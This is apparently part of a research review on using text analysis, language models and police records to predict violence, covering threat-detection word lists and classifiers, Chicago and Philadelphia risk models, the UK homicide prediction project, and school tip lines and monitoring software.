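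None of the studies predicts homicide. Three of the offenders in Brown and colleagues' sample had been convicted of murder, far too few to train or test a model on. The violent Stormfront users had attacked people, but the researchers did not separate killings from beatings. Wolfowicz and colleagues counted attacks whether or not anybody died.

Labelling errors are a less convincing explanation for the conflict. Some "non-violent" Stormfront users may have committed assaults that the informant never heard about, and some of Brown and colleagues' 48 unconvicted extremists may have escaped arrest or may act in future. Random errors usually make two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to produce opposite results. A systematic error could produce them if, for example, the informant remembered the most talkative users as people who only talked. The label "non-violent" would then partly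 describe how much they posted.

Scrivens and Chermak favour concealment as the explanation. In interviews, former violent extremists have described changing their online behaviour to avoid the police and anti-fascist groups. If so, a public forum would show little of what violent people were thinking. This fits the low counts on ordinary days but not the other Stormfront results, because someone trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to use extremist slogans three times as often as non-violent extremists, or to keep calls to action for the days when most people were reading.

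A better explanation is that what people conceal may depend on the platform. Brown and colleagues used leaked material from Iron March and Discord, where some users may have expected more privacy than on an open forum. People with plans might discuss ammunition on those sites but keep quiet on Stormfront. But the data also included Gab, and the published results combine all three sites, so they cannot show whether violent users spoke more freely on the less public ones. Researchers could test this directly by following the same people across open and closed platforms.

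In December 2025 Scrivens and Chermak were still calling for larger samples, replications on other platforms, and records of when each act of violence took place. Some newer research classifies content rather than people. *Lexical Patterns in (Non-)Violent Extremist Content Online*, for example, uses word lists to distinguish violent jihadist videos from non-violent Salafist ones. Software that did this perfectly would identify videos that promote violence, but not which of their viewers, or even which of their makers, would commit it.

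## What text-analysis software can measure

Developers build text-analysis software to detect threats in posts and to predict whether the people who wrote them will act. Researchers can check a threat detector by having people read the same posts and comparing the answers. They can check a prediction only by finding out what each person did afterwards.

It is easy to measure how threatening a post seems and describe the result as its writer's risk of committing violence. In *What's the Chatter?*, Sinclair, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked for language associated with violent threats in 3,513 posts linked to the Boogaloo Bois, an American extremist group. They rated each post by how specific its threat was and whether coders felt it was dangerous. Their findings can help software pick out posts that would alarm a reader, but the researchers did not test whether the people who wrote those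 posts were more likely to attack anyone.

Even threats are hard to define. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) relabelled 15,691 texts that earlier researchers had classed as threats or something similar. A text counted as a threat only if it announced harm, injury or punishment, mainly to intimidate or coerce somebody. By that definition, 56% of the texts were not threats. About half of the rejected texts came from a single category of "judicial" threats, which included slogans such as "Lock her up!", but 38% of the texts outside that category were rejected too. A program trained on the original labels would have learned to detect hostility as much as threats.

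### Word lists

The oldest and simplest tools count words. Van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020), in *The Grievance Dictionary*, built a list specifically for threat assessment. They first asked 21 specialists, who had 16 years' experience on average, what they look for when judging whether the writer of a threat will act. The answers produced 79 categories, and the lead author kept the 22 that a list of words could represent:

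- planning, deadline, surveillance, weaponry, violence, murder and threat
- grievance, hate, frustration, jealousy, fixation, paranoia and impostor
- desperation, loneliness, suicide, help seeking and relationship
- soldier, honour and God

Thirteen PhD students then suggested words for each category, and software added synonyms and words that occur in similar contexts. Finally, 2,318 online raters scored each word from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted its category. The full dictionary has 20,502 entries, but van der Vegt and colleagues tested a version with only the 3,643 that had an average rating of at least 7.

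A text's score in a category is the share of its words that belong to that category. This invented sentence has 20 words: "Please pray for our brave coach, who will fight this injustice until the league lets him save the old club." Five of them are examples that van der Vegt and colleagues give for their categories. "Pray" belongs to God, "brave" to honour, "fight" to violence, "injustice" to grievance and "save" to help seeking, so the sentence scores 5% in each of the five. The pupil's post about the third floor learning his name on Friday contains none of the example words, so on those words alone it would score zero in every category. One sentence is too short for a reliable score, but longer texts can produce similar results.

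Words in the same category are also only weakly correlated. Van der Vegt and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when texts that use one word from a category tend to use the others too. Alpha ranged from 0.15 for the grievance category to 0.41 for the soldier category. Word lists usually score lower than questionnaires, because people seldom repeat themselves in different words, but a score of 0.15 suggests that the grievance category hardly measures one common concept.

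### Why early classifiers scored so well

A classifier learns from labelled examples which features, such as scores from a word list, distinguish one kind of text from another. Van der Vegt and colleagues trained one on 4,572 excerpts from the manifestos of lone-actor terrorists and 680,792 ordinary posts from blogs and forums. It classified 97% of the texts correctly using the Grievance Dictionary, and 99% when they added LIWC, a general word-counting program that psychologists use. Other researchers had reported similar successes, including a classifier that was 90% accurate at distinguishing terrorists' texts from posts on Stormfront.

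These scores were high mainly because the task was easy. A manifesto about a coming war differs from a blog post about gardening in subject, style and purpose, and neo-Nazis differ from football fans in much the same way. The most informative category was "soldier".

The sample was also smaller than the number of excerpts suggests. All 4,572 came from only 22 manifestos, so a classifier could be trained and tested on different pages of the same manifesto. Researchers cannot easily find more manifestos. The database that van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill described for CREST contained about 25.

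Even in this easy test, the classifier that used only the Grievance Dictionary was right about just 17% of the texts it flagged as a terrorist's. It flagged 94% of the manifesto excerpts (its sensitivity) and correctly left 97% of the ordinary posts unflagged (its specificity). Together, these figures imply that the test had about 150 ordinary posts for every manifesto excerpt, the same ratio as in the full collection. With equal numbers of each, 97% of the flags would have been right.

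Van der Vegt and colleagues also tested their classifier in conditions closer to real use. They trained it on manifestos and blogs as before, then tested whether it could distinguish 500 Stormfront posts from 500 neutral forum posts. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the Grievance Dictionary alone, the classifier labelled all the Stormfront posts as extremist, but also 90% of the neutral ones. Brown and colleagues' fairer comparison of convicted and unconvicted extremists also produced a much more modest result than the manifesto studies.

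### Testing a list on text it chose

The way researchers choose test sentences can also make a word list look more accurate than it is. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examined an existing set of 2,000 sentences in five languages, which three annotators had rated for the Grievance Dictionary's 22 categories. Half the sentences were supposed to be ones the list scored highly, and the other half a random sample. On the high-scoring half, the list had an AUC of 0.686, meaning it ranked a sentence that expressed a category above one that did not about 69% of the time.

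On the other half, the AUC was 0.500, the same as guessing. The way these 1,000 sentences had been chosen guaranteed a result of about 0.5. The list had scored all of them below 0.05, and 985 at exactly zero, and it can't rank sentences when nearly all of them have the same score. The annotators still found at least one category in 228 of the sentences, all of which the list had missed, though usually they found only a slight or ambiguous trace.

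Tian and Rizoiu therefore built a new test from public Facebook posts, including 1,500 sentences drawn at random before they ran any software. Native speakers rated each sentence after reading the whole post. On the random sentences, the list's AUC was 0.628, which is better than chance but worse than you would expect from the original figure.

The raters found at least one of the 22 categories in 12.9% of the random sentences. The posts covered subjects such as protests, bushfires, the World Cup and Taylor Swift's tours, so the figure does not describe Facebook as a whole, but it shows how common this language is among people whom nobody has reason to suspect. Even if every sentence written by future attackers expressed one of the categories, a match would have a likelihood ratio of only about 8. A rarer category, such as weaponry, could be more informative.

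Unlike a list, a language model can use context. Tian and Rizoiu trained two versions of mDeBERTa, a fairly small model, to recognise the 22 categories. One version received only the sentence, and the other received the whole post with the sentence marked. They compared the results by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the sentences from highest to lowest score. For each sentence that really expresses the category, the calculation takes the share of sentences from the top of the ranking down to that one that do so, and then averages those shares.

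| System | Average precision, random text | AUC, random text | Average precision where the list was silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, a large language model given only instructions | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| mDeBERTa, sentence only | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| mDeBERTa, whole post | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| A similar model trained on human ratings | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

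Where the list had no matches, reading the whole post raised average precision from 0.14 to 0.20. About one in five of the sentences near the top of the ranking was then relevant, up from one in seven, but an analyst would still read mostly irrelevant sentences. The small trained models did better than the much larger Qwen3, which was given only instructions, so a general-purpose chatbot is not necessarily the best tool here.

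All these figures measure how closely the software agrees with human readers about what a sentence expresses. Tian and Rizoiu state that neither a word match nor a model's score is evidence of "intent, dangerousness, or future violence".

### Quotation, negation and irony

Many errors occur because people use the same words to make a threat, report one, deny violent intent or condemn violence. If a pupil writes, "He posted that everyone will die on Friday, so I told a teacher," software using a word list counts "die" towards the suicide category, although the pupil is reporting somebody else's threat. It makes the same kind of mistake with "I would never hurt anyone" and "We condemn these murders".

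Tian and Rizoiu first tried to fix this with rules that reduced a word's weight near signs of quotation, negation or condemnation. The rules raised the list's average precision on random text only from 0.21 to 0.23. Giving the language model the whole post worked better. The model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.34 on sentences with quoted or reported speech, from 0.18 to 0.29 on negated ones, and from 0.15 to 0.28 on those that only implied a grievance. The gain was smaller for condemnation (0.25 to 0.31), and none of the scores is high.

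Larger language models make some of these mistakes too. Those that Bruni and colleagues tested often mistook angry political statements, such as "All the FBI should be put in prison", for threats. They also missed an explicit call to shoot people because its author had stretched out the letters. The best model scored an average F1 of 0.72 across explicit threats, implicit threats and harmless texts. Another model reached 0.77 when the researchers first had it identify who would do what to whom. Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, found 22% of the explicit threats and 0.5% of the implicit ones.

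Bruni and colleagues tested only small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Grok 3, so newer ones would probably do better. The scores for implicit threats are also uncertain because language models wrote more than four-fifths of the implicit threats in the dataset, and invented threats may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

Irony is a harder problem, because people often can't recognise it either. K-12 Dive reports that in a study of school shooting threats co-written by David Riedman, founder of a database of American school shootings, it was difficult to tell in 40% of cases whether the threat was real or a joke. Software can't learn the difference from examples that people were unable to label. Some attackers also use irony to deceive. Tian and Rizoiu note that the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 filled his manifesto with in-jokes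 and quotations meant to mislead anyone who took them literally.

### Counting threats against officials

Errors matter less when the aim is to count threats rather than judge the people who made them. In *Tick tock traitor*, Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) of ISD, an organisation that studies extremism, used language models to measure violent rhetoric against 26 prominent American officials between October 2021 and September 2025. They searched X, Reddit, BlueSky, YouTube and online forums for the officials' names near violent keywords, found about 16 million posts, and took a random 5% sample of roughly 800,000.

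GPT-4o mini first removed unrelated posts. GPT-4o then applied stricter criteria to the rest and labelled about 12,500 as violent. A further step identified whom each post targeted, leaving about 8,500 aimed at the chosen officials. The definition covered explicit and veiled threats, wishes for someone's death and some dehumanising language. "I hope you die" would count, but probably not under Bruni and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't announce any action.

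Doctor and colleagues validated the classifier against 700 posts they had coded by hand, and reported an F1 of 0.80, with two false positives and two false negatives. Those figures imply that the sample contained only about ten violent posts, of which the classifier found eight. The classifier made four errors in 700 posts, while a program that flagged nothing would have made only about ten. Eight of the classifier's ten flags were right, but with so few flags, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The initial search also missed threats that used none of the keywords, so these never reached the classifier.

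The classifier is still useful for following trends. If its error rate stays roughly constant, a rise in flagged posts reflects a real rise. Violent posts increased by 241% between the first and last years of the study, while all posts with an official's name near a violent keyword increased by 179%. The violent share of those posts therefore grew by about a fifth, and most of the increase in violent posts came from the growth in the total. A police force could use these figures to decide when officials need extra protection. The figures don't show which posters are dangerous, and Doctor and colleagues did not test whether the people who wrote the flagged posts later attacked anyone.

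### Hostile language and violent intent

A good threat detector could rank authors in the wrong order of risk. In *Perseus's Shield*, Hurt (2025) analysed 14 real threat texts and found more hostility in those whose authors did not act. Authors who went on to violence showed more of what Hurt calls sensitivity to consensus reality, which seems to mean paying attention to how other people see things.

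Earlier studies had similar findings. *Pledging to harm* (Hurt and Grant, 2018) compared the language of people who did and did not carry out their violent fantasies. Hurt's doctoral thesis, also titled *Pledging to Harm* (2020), found more violent ideas in the texts of those who did not act, and more moral judgements in the texts of those who did. Hurt suggests that the first group was announcing violence and the second was explaining it. Someone who has already decided to attack may care more about justifying the attack than about frightening people.

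This fits the finding that non-violent Stormfront users called for violence more often than violent ones. But the thesis covered only six threats that were carried out and eight that were not. Even if a sign appeared in five of the six and two of the eight, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results are a good reason not to treat the most menacing message as the most urgent, but they are far too weak to show that a very hostile author is safe.

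### Language models compared with expert assessors

Researchers have recently begun to give language models the same cases as threat assessors. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (*Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the TRAP-18, a structured guide for assessing possible lone-actor terrorists. The guide covers the eight warning behaviours and ten longer-term characteristics, such as mental disorder and thwarted ambitions at work. They gave GPT-4o a teaching guide and an anonymised file on one real case, and two trained people coded the same file.

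GPT-4o and two people agreed on all eight warning behaviours, finding fixation, leakage and a direct threat but not the other five. On the ten longer-term characteristics, GPT-4o agreed with one person on eight and with the other on six, while the two people agreed with each other on eight. Each person took between two and a half and three hours, and GPT-4o took less than two minutes.

The time saved is impressive, but a second run showed that the coding could be unstable. The researchers reworded one item, about failing to join a group, because GPT-4o had misread its double negative. In the second run, the model coded that item correctly but changed its coding of the man's history of criminal violence from absent to present, although both human coders had marked it absent. An assessor who relied on the second run could have overestimated the danger because of this factual error. One case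 is too few to establish how often the model would match experts. Meloy, one of the researchers, owns the TRAP-18 and earns money from it.

In a larger comparison, Riedman's dissertation (summarised in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*) gave six language models six fictitious school threats that 245 police officers had rated in an earlier study. The models' severity ratings were within one point of the officers' average and varied less than the officers' ratings. Riedman suggests that a model could support human assessors, or even be the only assessor in a rural school with no trained staff.

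The greater consistency is an advantage, since the thirteen assessors who read the same threatening letter disagreed so much. But the dissertation treats the officers' average rating as the right answer, and because the threats were fictitious, there are no outcomes to check it against. If officers overrate the danger of hostile language, a model that matches their ratings will too. The evidence supports using a model alongside a human assessor, but not as a school's only assessor.

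Models may also rate people as higher risk than experts do. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study, used invented cases and the HCR-20, a structured guide to violence risk. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than the experts' did, but they were consistently higher, and the models often recommended more intensive supervision. The models also put more weight on a person's history, which cannot improve. A team that adopted such a model could spend more of its time on people who pose little danger.

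### The VISOR-P checklist

Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill offer six questions, abbreviated as VISOR-P, for anyone considering a language-based threat assessment tool. If the answer to any question is no, they urge police and policymakers not to use the tool, or at least to reconsider seriously. The table applies the questions to a hypothetical use of the Grievance Dictionary to predict violence.

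| Criterion | Question | Grievance Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the tool rest on a valid comparison between violent and non-violent texts? | No. The main comparisons were with ordinary blogs and with forum users whose history of violence was unknown |
| Indicators | Is it clear which features of language it uses, and how it measures them? | Yes. The words, ratings and scoring method are public |
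| Scientific quality | Has peer-reviewed research validated it? | Only for telling different kinds of text apart |
| Openness | Is it clear what data the developers used and how the tool reaches its result? | Yes |
| Relevance | Are the features relevant to the outcome? | Plausibly. Experienced assessors suggested them, but the tests did not link them to later violence |
| Performance | Do the developers report results on new data? | Yes, but accuracy fell to 51–55% on a different kind of text |

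The dictionary therefore fails as a way to predict violence, mainly because it falls short on validity. Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill, who all helped to build it, say they know of no tool that meets all six criteria. They intend the dictionary for measurement. An investigator with 10,000 pages of a suspect's writing could use it to find the passages about weapons, then read those passages and decide what they mean.

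### Measurement or prediction

The shortage of data and the rarity of attacks are not their only reasons for favouring measurement. They also warn against assuming that machine learning can predict human behaviour because it has succeeded elsewhere, for example in working out the structures of proteins. There may be no reliable pattern in what people write before they attack, and no method can find a pattern that does not exist. Measurement does not depend on such a pattern, since software can count references to weapons accurately even if the count predicts nothing.

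A developer could argue that measurement and prediction are hard to separate in practice. If software shows an assessor the 50 posts with the most weapons talk, it influences whose case gets attention, and a human may never assess the people who wrote the other posts. Somebody should therefore check whether the people at the top of the list are more dangerous than those below, which is a test of prediction regardless of what the developer calls the tool.

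The openness criterion is also debatable. Companies do not publish everything that went into models such as GPT-4o, and nobody can fully explain how these models reach an answer. A strict reading of the checklist would rule out every tool built on them, however well the tool performed. A buyer could test a closed tool on old cases whose outcomes the developer has never seen. That would be better evidence of accuracy than a published word list, although it would not help a person who wants to know why the tool flagged them.

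The developer's best answer is that, although there are too few manifestos to train a model to predict mass killings, there are many more reported threats with known outcomes, such as those in the Florida school records. Few of those threats ended in serious injury, however. If schools kept the wording of each threat, researchers could train a model on cases from some districts and test whether it ranked cases in other districts better than the school teams did. This could show whether software improves triage, but not who will kill.

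## Systems that score individuals for serious violence

The best evidence for scoring individuals comes from police records, which contain thousands of cases with known outcomes. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used such records to predict who in Chicago would be shot. Within 18 months, 83 (16.6%) of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot. That was 19 times the rate among everyone the model scored and 106 times the rate in the city as a whole.

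The researchers started with 12.7 million police records from 1999 to 2019. They scored only people who had at least one arrest, or two reports of being a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. For each person they calculated 1,411 features, including age, home area and the number of arrests for armed robbery in the past two years. They also counted arrests and victimizations among the person's associates. Two people counted as associates if they were arrested in the same incident, or if one was a suspect and the other a victim in the same crime.

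Their model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They trained it on earlier periods and tested it on what happened to 327,181 people in the 18 months from April 2018. This is a harder test than researchers gave the formulas for convicted threateners in Victoria and for Palestinian attackers.

The model's probabilities were also well calibrated on average. This matters for the dispute about individual scores because it shows that a computer can produce usable probabilities of a serious and fairly rare event.

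The model still missed most victims. The 500 people with the highest predicted risk included 2% of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago during the period. A third of the victims had too little recent contact with the police to receive a score. When Heller and colleagues expanded the group to the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk, it included 11.5% of the victims.

### Using a score to offer help

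Of the top 500, 417 were not shot, so five in six flags were wrong. By the rule for weighing false alarms, acting on the flags is worthwhile if the benefit of helping a future victim is more than five times the loss from helping someone who was never going to be shot. A place on a support programme easily meets that condition if the programme works. Heller and colleagues estimate that halving the risk for these 500 people would justify spending up to $190,900 on each. The estimate depends heavily on a survey-based figure of $2.3 million for the social cost of one gunshot injury.

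A Chicago programme called READI has used a closely related model in this way. Community organisations received publicly available information about the men the model identified, and offered them a voluntary place. The police received no information about them. Outreach workers also referred men they knew, who responded better on average than those the model had found. But serious violence fell only among the men whom outreach workers referred and the model also rated as high risk. The score and human judgement together were therefore better at identifying the men who benefited than either was alone.

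### Why killers are harder to find

Heller and colleagues had an advantage that someone trying to predict killings would lack. Chicago's shootings are concentrated among people with recent police contact, so the average person in the test already had a 0.9% chance of being shot. People who were shot were about 23 times as likely to be in the top 500 as people who weren't (a likelihood ratio of about 23). If a flag for future killers were equally informative, and 5 in every 100,000 people killed someone, only about 1 in 880 people flagged would kill someone.

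Gunshot victims are also easier to identify than the people who shoot them. Most victims get medical care, and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot injuries to the police. But in the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings. A model trained on arrests would partly predict whom the police tend to catch. Heller and colleagues therefore predicted victims, and they warn that their results give no basis for treating a likely victim as a likely shooter.

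Police records may be even less useful for planned attacks. Few of the assassins and would-be assassins in the Secret Service study had been arrested for violent crime, so a model based on arrest histories would probably have ranked most of them low.

### Forecasting murder charges in Philadelphia

*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) was an early attempt to forecast homicide specifically. It used more than 60,000 cases from Philadelphia's probation and parole department to predict whether each person would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years of starting supervision. It included attempts because whether a shooting victim dies often depends on luck and medical care.

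The department's officials agreed that missing a future offender was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Berk and colleagues adjusted their model, a random forest, until it produced about ten false alarms for every case it missed. They built the model on 30,000 cases and tested it on the other 33,190.

| | Charged within two years | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
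| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

The forecast flagged 43% of the people who were later charged. Of the people it flagged, 6.3% were later charged, compared with 1.0% of the whole test group, which amounts to about 15 false alarms for every correct flag. Berk and colleagues mention about 12, based on the cases they used to build the model. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appear to have led to an arrest.

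If the officials' ratio is taken literally, using the forecasts would be worse than flagging nobody. With each false alarm counted as one unit of harm and each missed case as ten, flagging nobody would result in 3,450 units and using the forecasts in 4,173, even if every correct flag prevented a crime. The model had the intended ratio of false alarms to missed cases, but whether flagging is worthwhile depends on the number of false alarms per correct flag. A missed case would have to be at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm for flagging to be worthwhile. The officials might well have accepted a higher ratio, since they thought that extra services for a wrongly flagged person might be a good idea anyway.

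The department set up a special unit for people the model flagged. Its officers handled fewer than 20 cases each, instead of the usual 150 to 200, and could offer therapy and help with job skills. Some people flagged committed new crimes before the unit could help them. Two others on parole were shot dead. Berk and colleagues proposed a randomised trial of the services, because an accurate forecast does not show that the services prevent violence.

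### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Unlike READI, Chicago's police gave the names of high-risk people to their commanders. The first version of this Strategic Subject List, distributed in March 2013, contained 426 people. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated it for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

The model used only two facts about each person to estimate who was likely to be murdered. The first was how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims. The second was the same count among people arrested with those associates. More recent links counted for more. Police headquarters then reviewed the results, adding some names and removing others, so the list was not simply the 426 highest scores.

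Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. In seven of the 22 districts, officers went to find the people listed, and in ten they contacted those they happened to notice. The other five did some of both. Only one district sent a commander to people's homes with a representative of a group that arranged social services.

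Saunders and colleagues compared the people on the list with others who had similar arrest records and risk scores. Over the following year:

- People on the list were 39% more likely to have some recorded interaction with the police.
- They were no more or less likely to be shot or murdered, as far as the study could tell.
- They were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

The second result does not rule out a benefit, because the margin of error for the odds of being shot runs from a fall of nearly two-thirds to a rise of three-quarters. City-wide homicides fell after the list was introduced, but they had already been falling. The increase in arrests is also uncertain, because only nine people on the list and five in the matched comparison group were arrested for a shooting.

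The police department explained the arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for possible suspects when a shooting happened. People whom the model had picked out as likely murder victims became suspects because of their place on the list. The department may have solved more shootings as a result, but the study found no sign that it prevented any.

Only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were on the list, and they made up 0.7% of those listed. The developers later said that an improved version was much better, with 29% of its top 400 involved in gun violence over 18 months. That figure is hard to compare with the 16.6% in Heller and colleagues' study because "involved" may cover suspects as well as victims. If police use a list to choose suspects, the list itself will make some of its predictions come true.

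The list also grew far beyond its original purpose. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, by 2016 more than 280,000 people, about one for every ten residents, had scores high enough to attract the department's attention. The department stopped using the scores in 2019.

Other programmes that concentrate on a few high-risk people have done better. The R Street Institute cites a review of about two dozen evaluations of focused deterrence, in which police warn people directly and offer them services and community support. Most of the programmes reduced violence. Saunders and colleagues note that police and community members chose participants for such programmes without predictive software. The results therefore suggest that what happens to people after they are identified matters at least as much as how they are identified.

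### The British homicide project

Officials in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) to score offenders since 2001. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that OASys held more than seven million reoffending scores. Staff also use a formula to estimate the chance of a seriously harmful offence within two years, and they combine the estimate with their own judgement.

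A newer project caused much more alarm. In 2025 Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published documents about what the government had called the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project, describes a pilot to test whether newer statistical methods and local police data would improve on the existing formula. The people studied had all been convicted before 2015 and had a full OASys assessment. The ministry said the work was "for research purposes only", would not affect any individual's treatment, and would not supply predictions to the police under its plans at the time.

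Statewatch's *Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* cites documents that refer to "future operationalisation", which suggests that officials planned to use the system eventually. Greater Manchester Police agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, and Statewatch says these included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry said it had acquired police data only on people in its study group. Both statements could be true if the victims and witnesses also had convictions.

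The data also included markers for mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, which the ministry expected at the planning stage to have "significant predictive power".

The Ministry of Justice originally expected to finish the project by the end of 2024. That October, its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024) stated that the project's status had changed too little to justify a new answer, and that nobody had carried out an internal review. The government later renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*.

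In December 2025 the government published *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, which appears to be the project's report, since its aims closely match those of the pilot. The Ministry of Justice says the study began with a request from the prime minister in 2021. The study covers serious violence by people already on probation, which is a more promising target than murder in the general population because serious violence is more common, people on probation are already at higher risk, and probation staff supervise them with or without a score.

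The government is also considering predictive methods for children. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative analytics for youth justice* (2026) describes an advisory panel, set up in early 2026 and chaired by a minister, on using data to identify vulnerable children and offer them support. Sharing records between teachers, social workers, youth justice workers and police could allow machine learning, but the ministry acknowledges it could also introduce bias or draw children into the criminal justice system.

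### Which information made the predictions work

Heller and colleagues removed groups of features from their model and retrained it to test which ones mattered. They also tried much simpler models. For each version, the table shows how many of the 4,244 highest-ranked people later became shooting victims.

| Model | Victims found |
|---|---|
| Full model, 1,411 features | 486 |
| Without the person's own arrests | 432 |
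| Without the person's own arrests or any information about associates | 383 |
| Same method, ten best features only | 464 |
| Simple linear model, all features | 443 |
| Simple linear model, ten best features only | 419 |

A person's own arrests mattered most in these comparisons. Future victims the model ranked in this top group had an average of 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for the victims it ranked lower. Ten features predicted nearly as well as 1,411, much as in the Fragile Families Challenge. In Philadelphia the most important predictors were also simple: age, age at first contact with the adult courts, and number of earlier gun convictions.

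None of these models used social media, and the five data sources that the British ministry listed in 2023 were official records from probation, prisons and police. The models' results therefore cannot show whether online language would improve a score, but they do show how to test this.

Associates' records help to predict shootings when the model has no data on a person's own arrests, but removing them from the full model makes little difference, because the person's own record already contains much of the same information. The same could be true of social media posts. Software might distinguish violent from non-violent people by their posts and still not improve predictions for an agency that already knows their ages and arrest histories. To find out, a developer would have to train one model on records and another on records plus posts, then compare their predictions for people who were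 not in the training data.

The gain from adding social media data would have to be fairly large for a study to detect it. When researchers removed people's own arrests from the Chicago model, it identified 54 fewer victims, and they could establish that difference statistically because 2,827 people in their test had been shot. A study of killings would have far fewer outcomes. It would also have to match accounts to real people, and would miss anyone who posted anonymously or only in private groups.

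The case for including posts is strongest for people with little or no official record. A third of Chicago's shooting victims had no score, and a pupil planning a school attack may never have been arrested. Posts can also change within hours, while an arrest history may stay the same for years. But scoring people without a police record gives up much of the advantage of starting with a high-risk group. The 1,417 unscored victims came from the roughly 2.4 million people in Chicago without a score, so only about 1 in 1,700 of that group was shot.

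In a project described by the College of Policing, British researchers will analyse officers' written notes to help identify high-risk perpetrators of violence against women and girls. Even if the notes improve predictions, social media posts might not, because officers may record things that a man chose not to reveal in his posts, such as past threats against his partner or the fact that he owns a knife.

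Some police have used social media to rate individuals before such tests were done. In the mid-2010s, police in Fresno, California, used Beware, commercial software that gave people and addresses a green, yellow or red threat rating. It drew on public records, commercial databases and social media posts, and its maker kept the formula secret. The police could have tested the software without knowing the formula, by comparing its ratings with what officers found at each address. To learn whether the posts made the ratings more accurate, they would also have needed ratings made without the posts.

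## Monitoring and referral by schools, police and technology companies

A warning can prevent an attack only if it reaches someone who recognizes it and can act on it. On 5 January 2018, a person close to a 19-year-old man in Florida called the FBI's national tip line. The caller described the man's guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing posts, and feared he would attack a school. Forty days later, the man killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland.

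### Where the Parkland warnings stopped

Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that its staff should have treated the call as a possible threat to life and passed it to the Miami field office, which never received it. The bureau had also been warned in September 2017, when a man in Mississippi reported a YouTube comment by someone who said he was going to be a professional school shooter. The commenter had used his real name, but agents could not identify him and closed the case.

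The person who took the January call found that closed case. The call identified an author for the previously unattributed comment, making the two reports together far more alarming than either alone. The call-taker consulted a supervisor, and they took no further action. The county sheriff's office had also received warnings, including one in November 2017 that he could be a school shooter in the making.

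Better prediction would have added little here, because almost any method of sorting cases would have put a named man with guns, a stated wish to kill and a likely type of target near the top. The failure came at the next step, when the caller's information did not reach an agent who could visit the man.

The tip line was handling more than a million calls and online messages a year, and that volume makes such failures hard to eliminate. If 1% of a million messages concerned a threat to life, and staff misjudged 1% of those, they would mishandle 100 urgent warnings a year.

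### Anonymous reporting lines

Pennsylvania opened a reporting line for schools, Safe2Say Something, in January 2019. Pupils can send tips anonymously by app, website or telephone. Analysts at a centre run by the state attorney general read the tips around the clock and can send questions back to the pupil. They then pass each tip to a team at the school and, if somebody's life may be in danger, to the county's emergency dispatchers. When both receive a tip, it is less likely to go unanswered because one of them closed it by mistake.

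Legislators created the tip line after the Parkland school shooting, and it received about 23,500 tips in its first six months. Most were about problems other than school shootings. Bullying, self-harm and suicidal thoughts were among the most common subjects.

Researchers at the University of Michigan studied a similar system in North Carolina, which received about 18,000 tips between 2019 and 2023. About one in ten mentioned a firearm. The tips led to more than 1,000 confirmed mental health interventions, and the programme credited them with preventing 38 acts of school violence. Up to six of these were planned attacks, or at most one for every 3,000 tips. Nobody can confirm that all six would have happened, but the mental health interventions alone would make the tip line worth having.

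Reporting lines depend on people using them. In the Rockefeller Institute's data on 175 mass shooters, an anonymous line had received a report about only one. Many of the shooters were adults with no connection to a school, and some attacked before such lines were common, so this is weak evidence about how well the lines work for pupils.

### Software that scans pupils' accounts

Schools also buy software to find warning signs that nobody has reported. Software from Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, scans the documents, emails and chats in pupils' school accounts and flags text and images that suggest violence, self-harm, bullying or drug use. Gaggle's reviewers then discard what they consider harmless and alert the school to the rest, by telephone if the case looks urgent.

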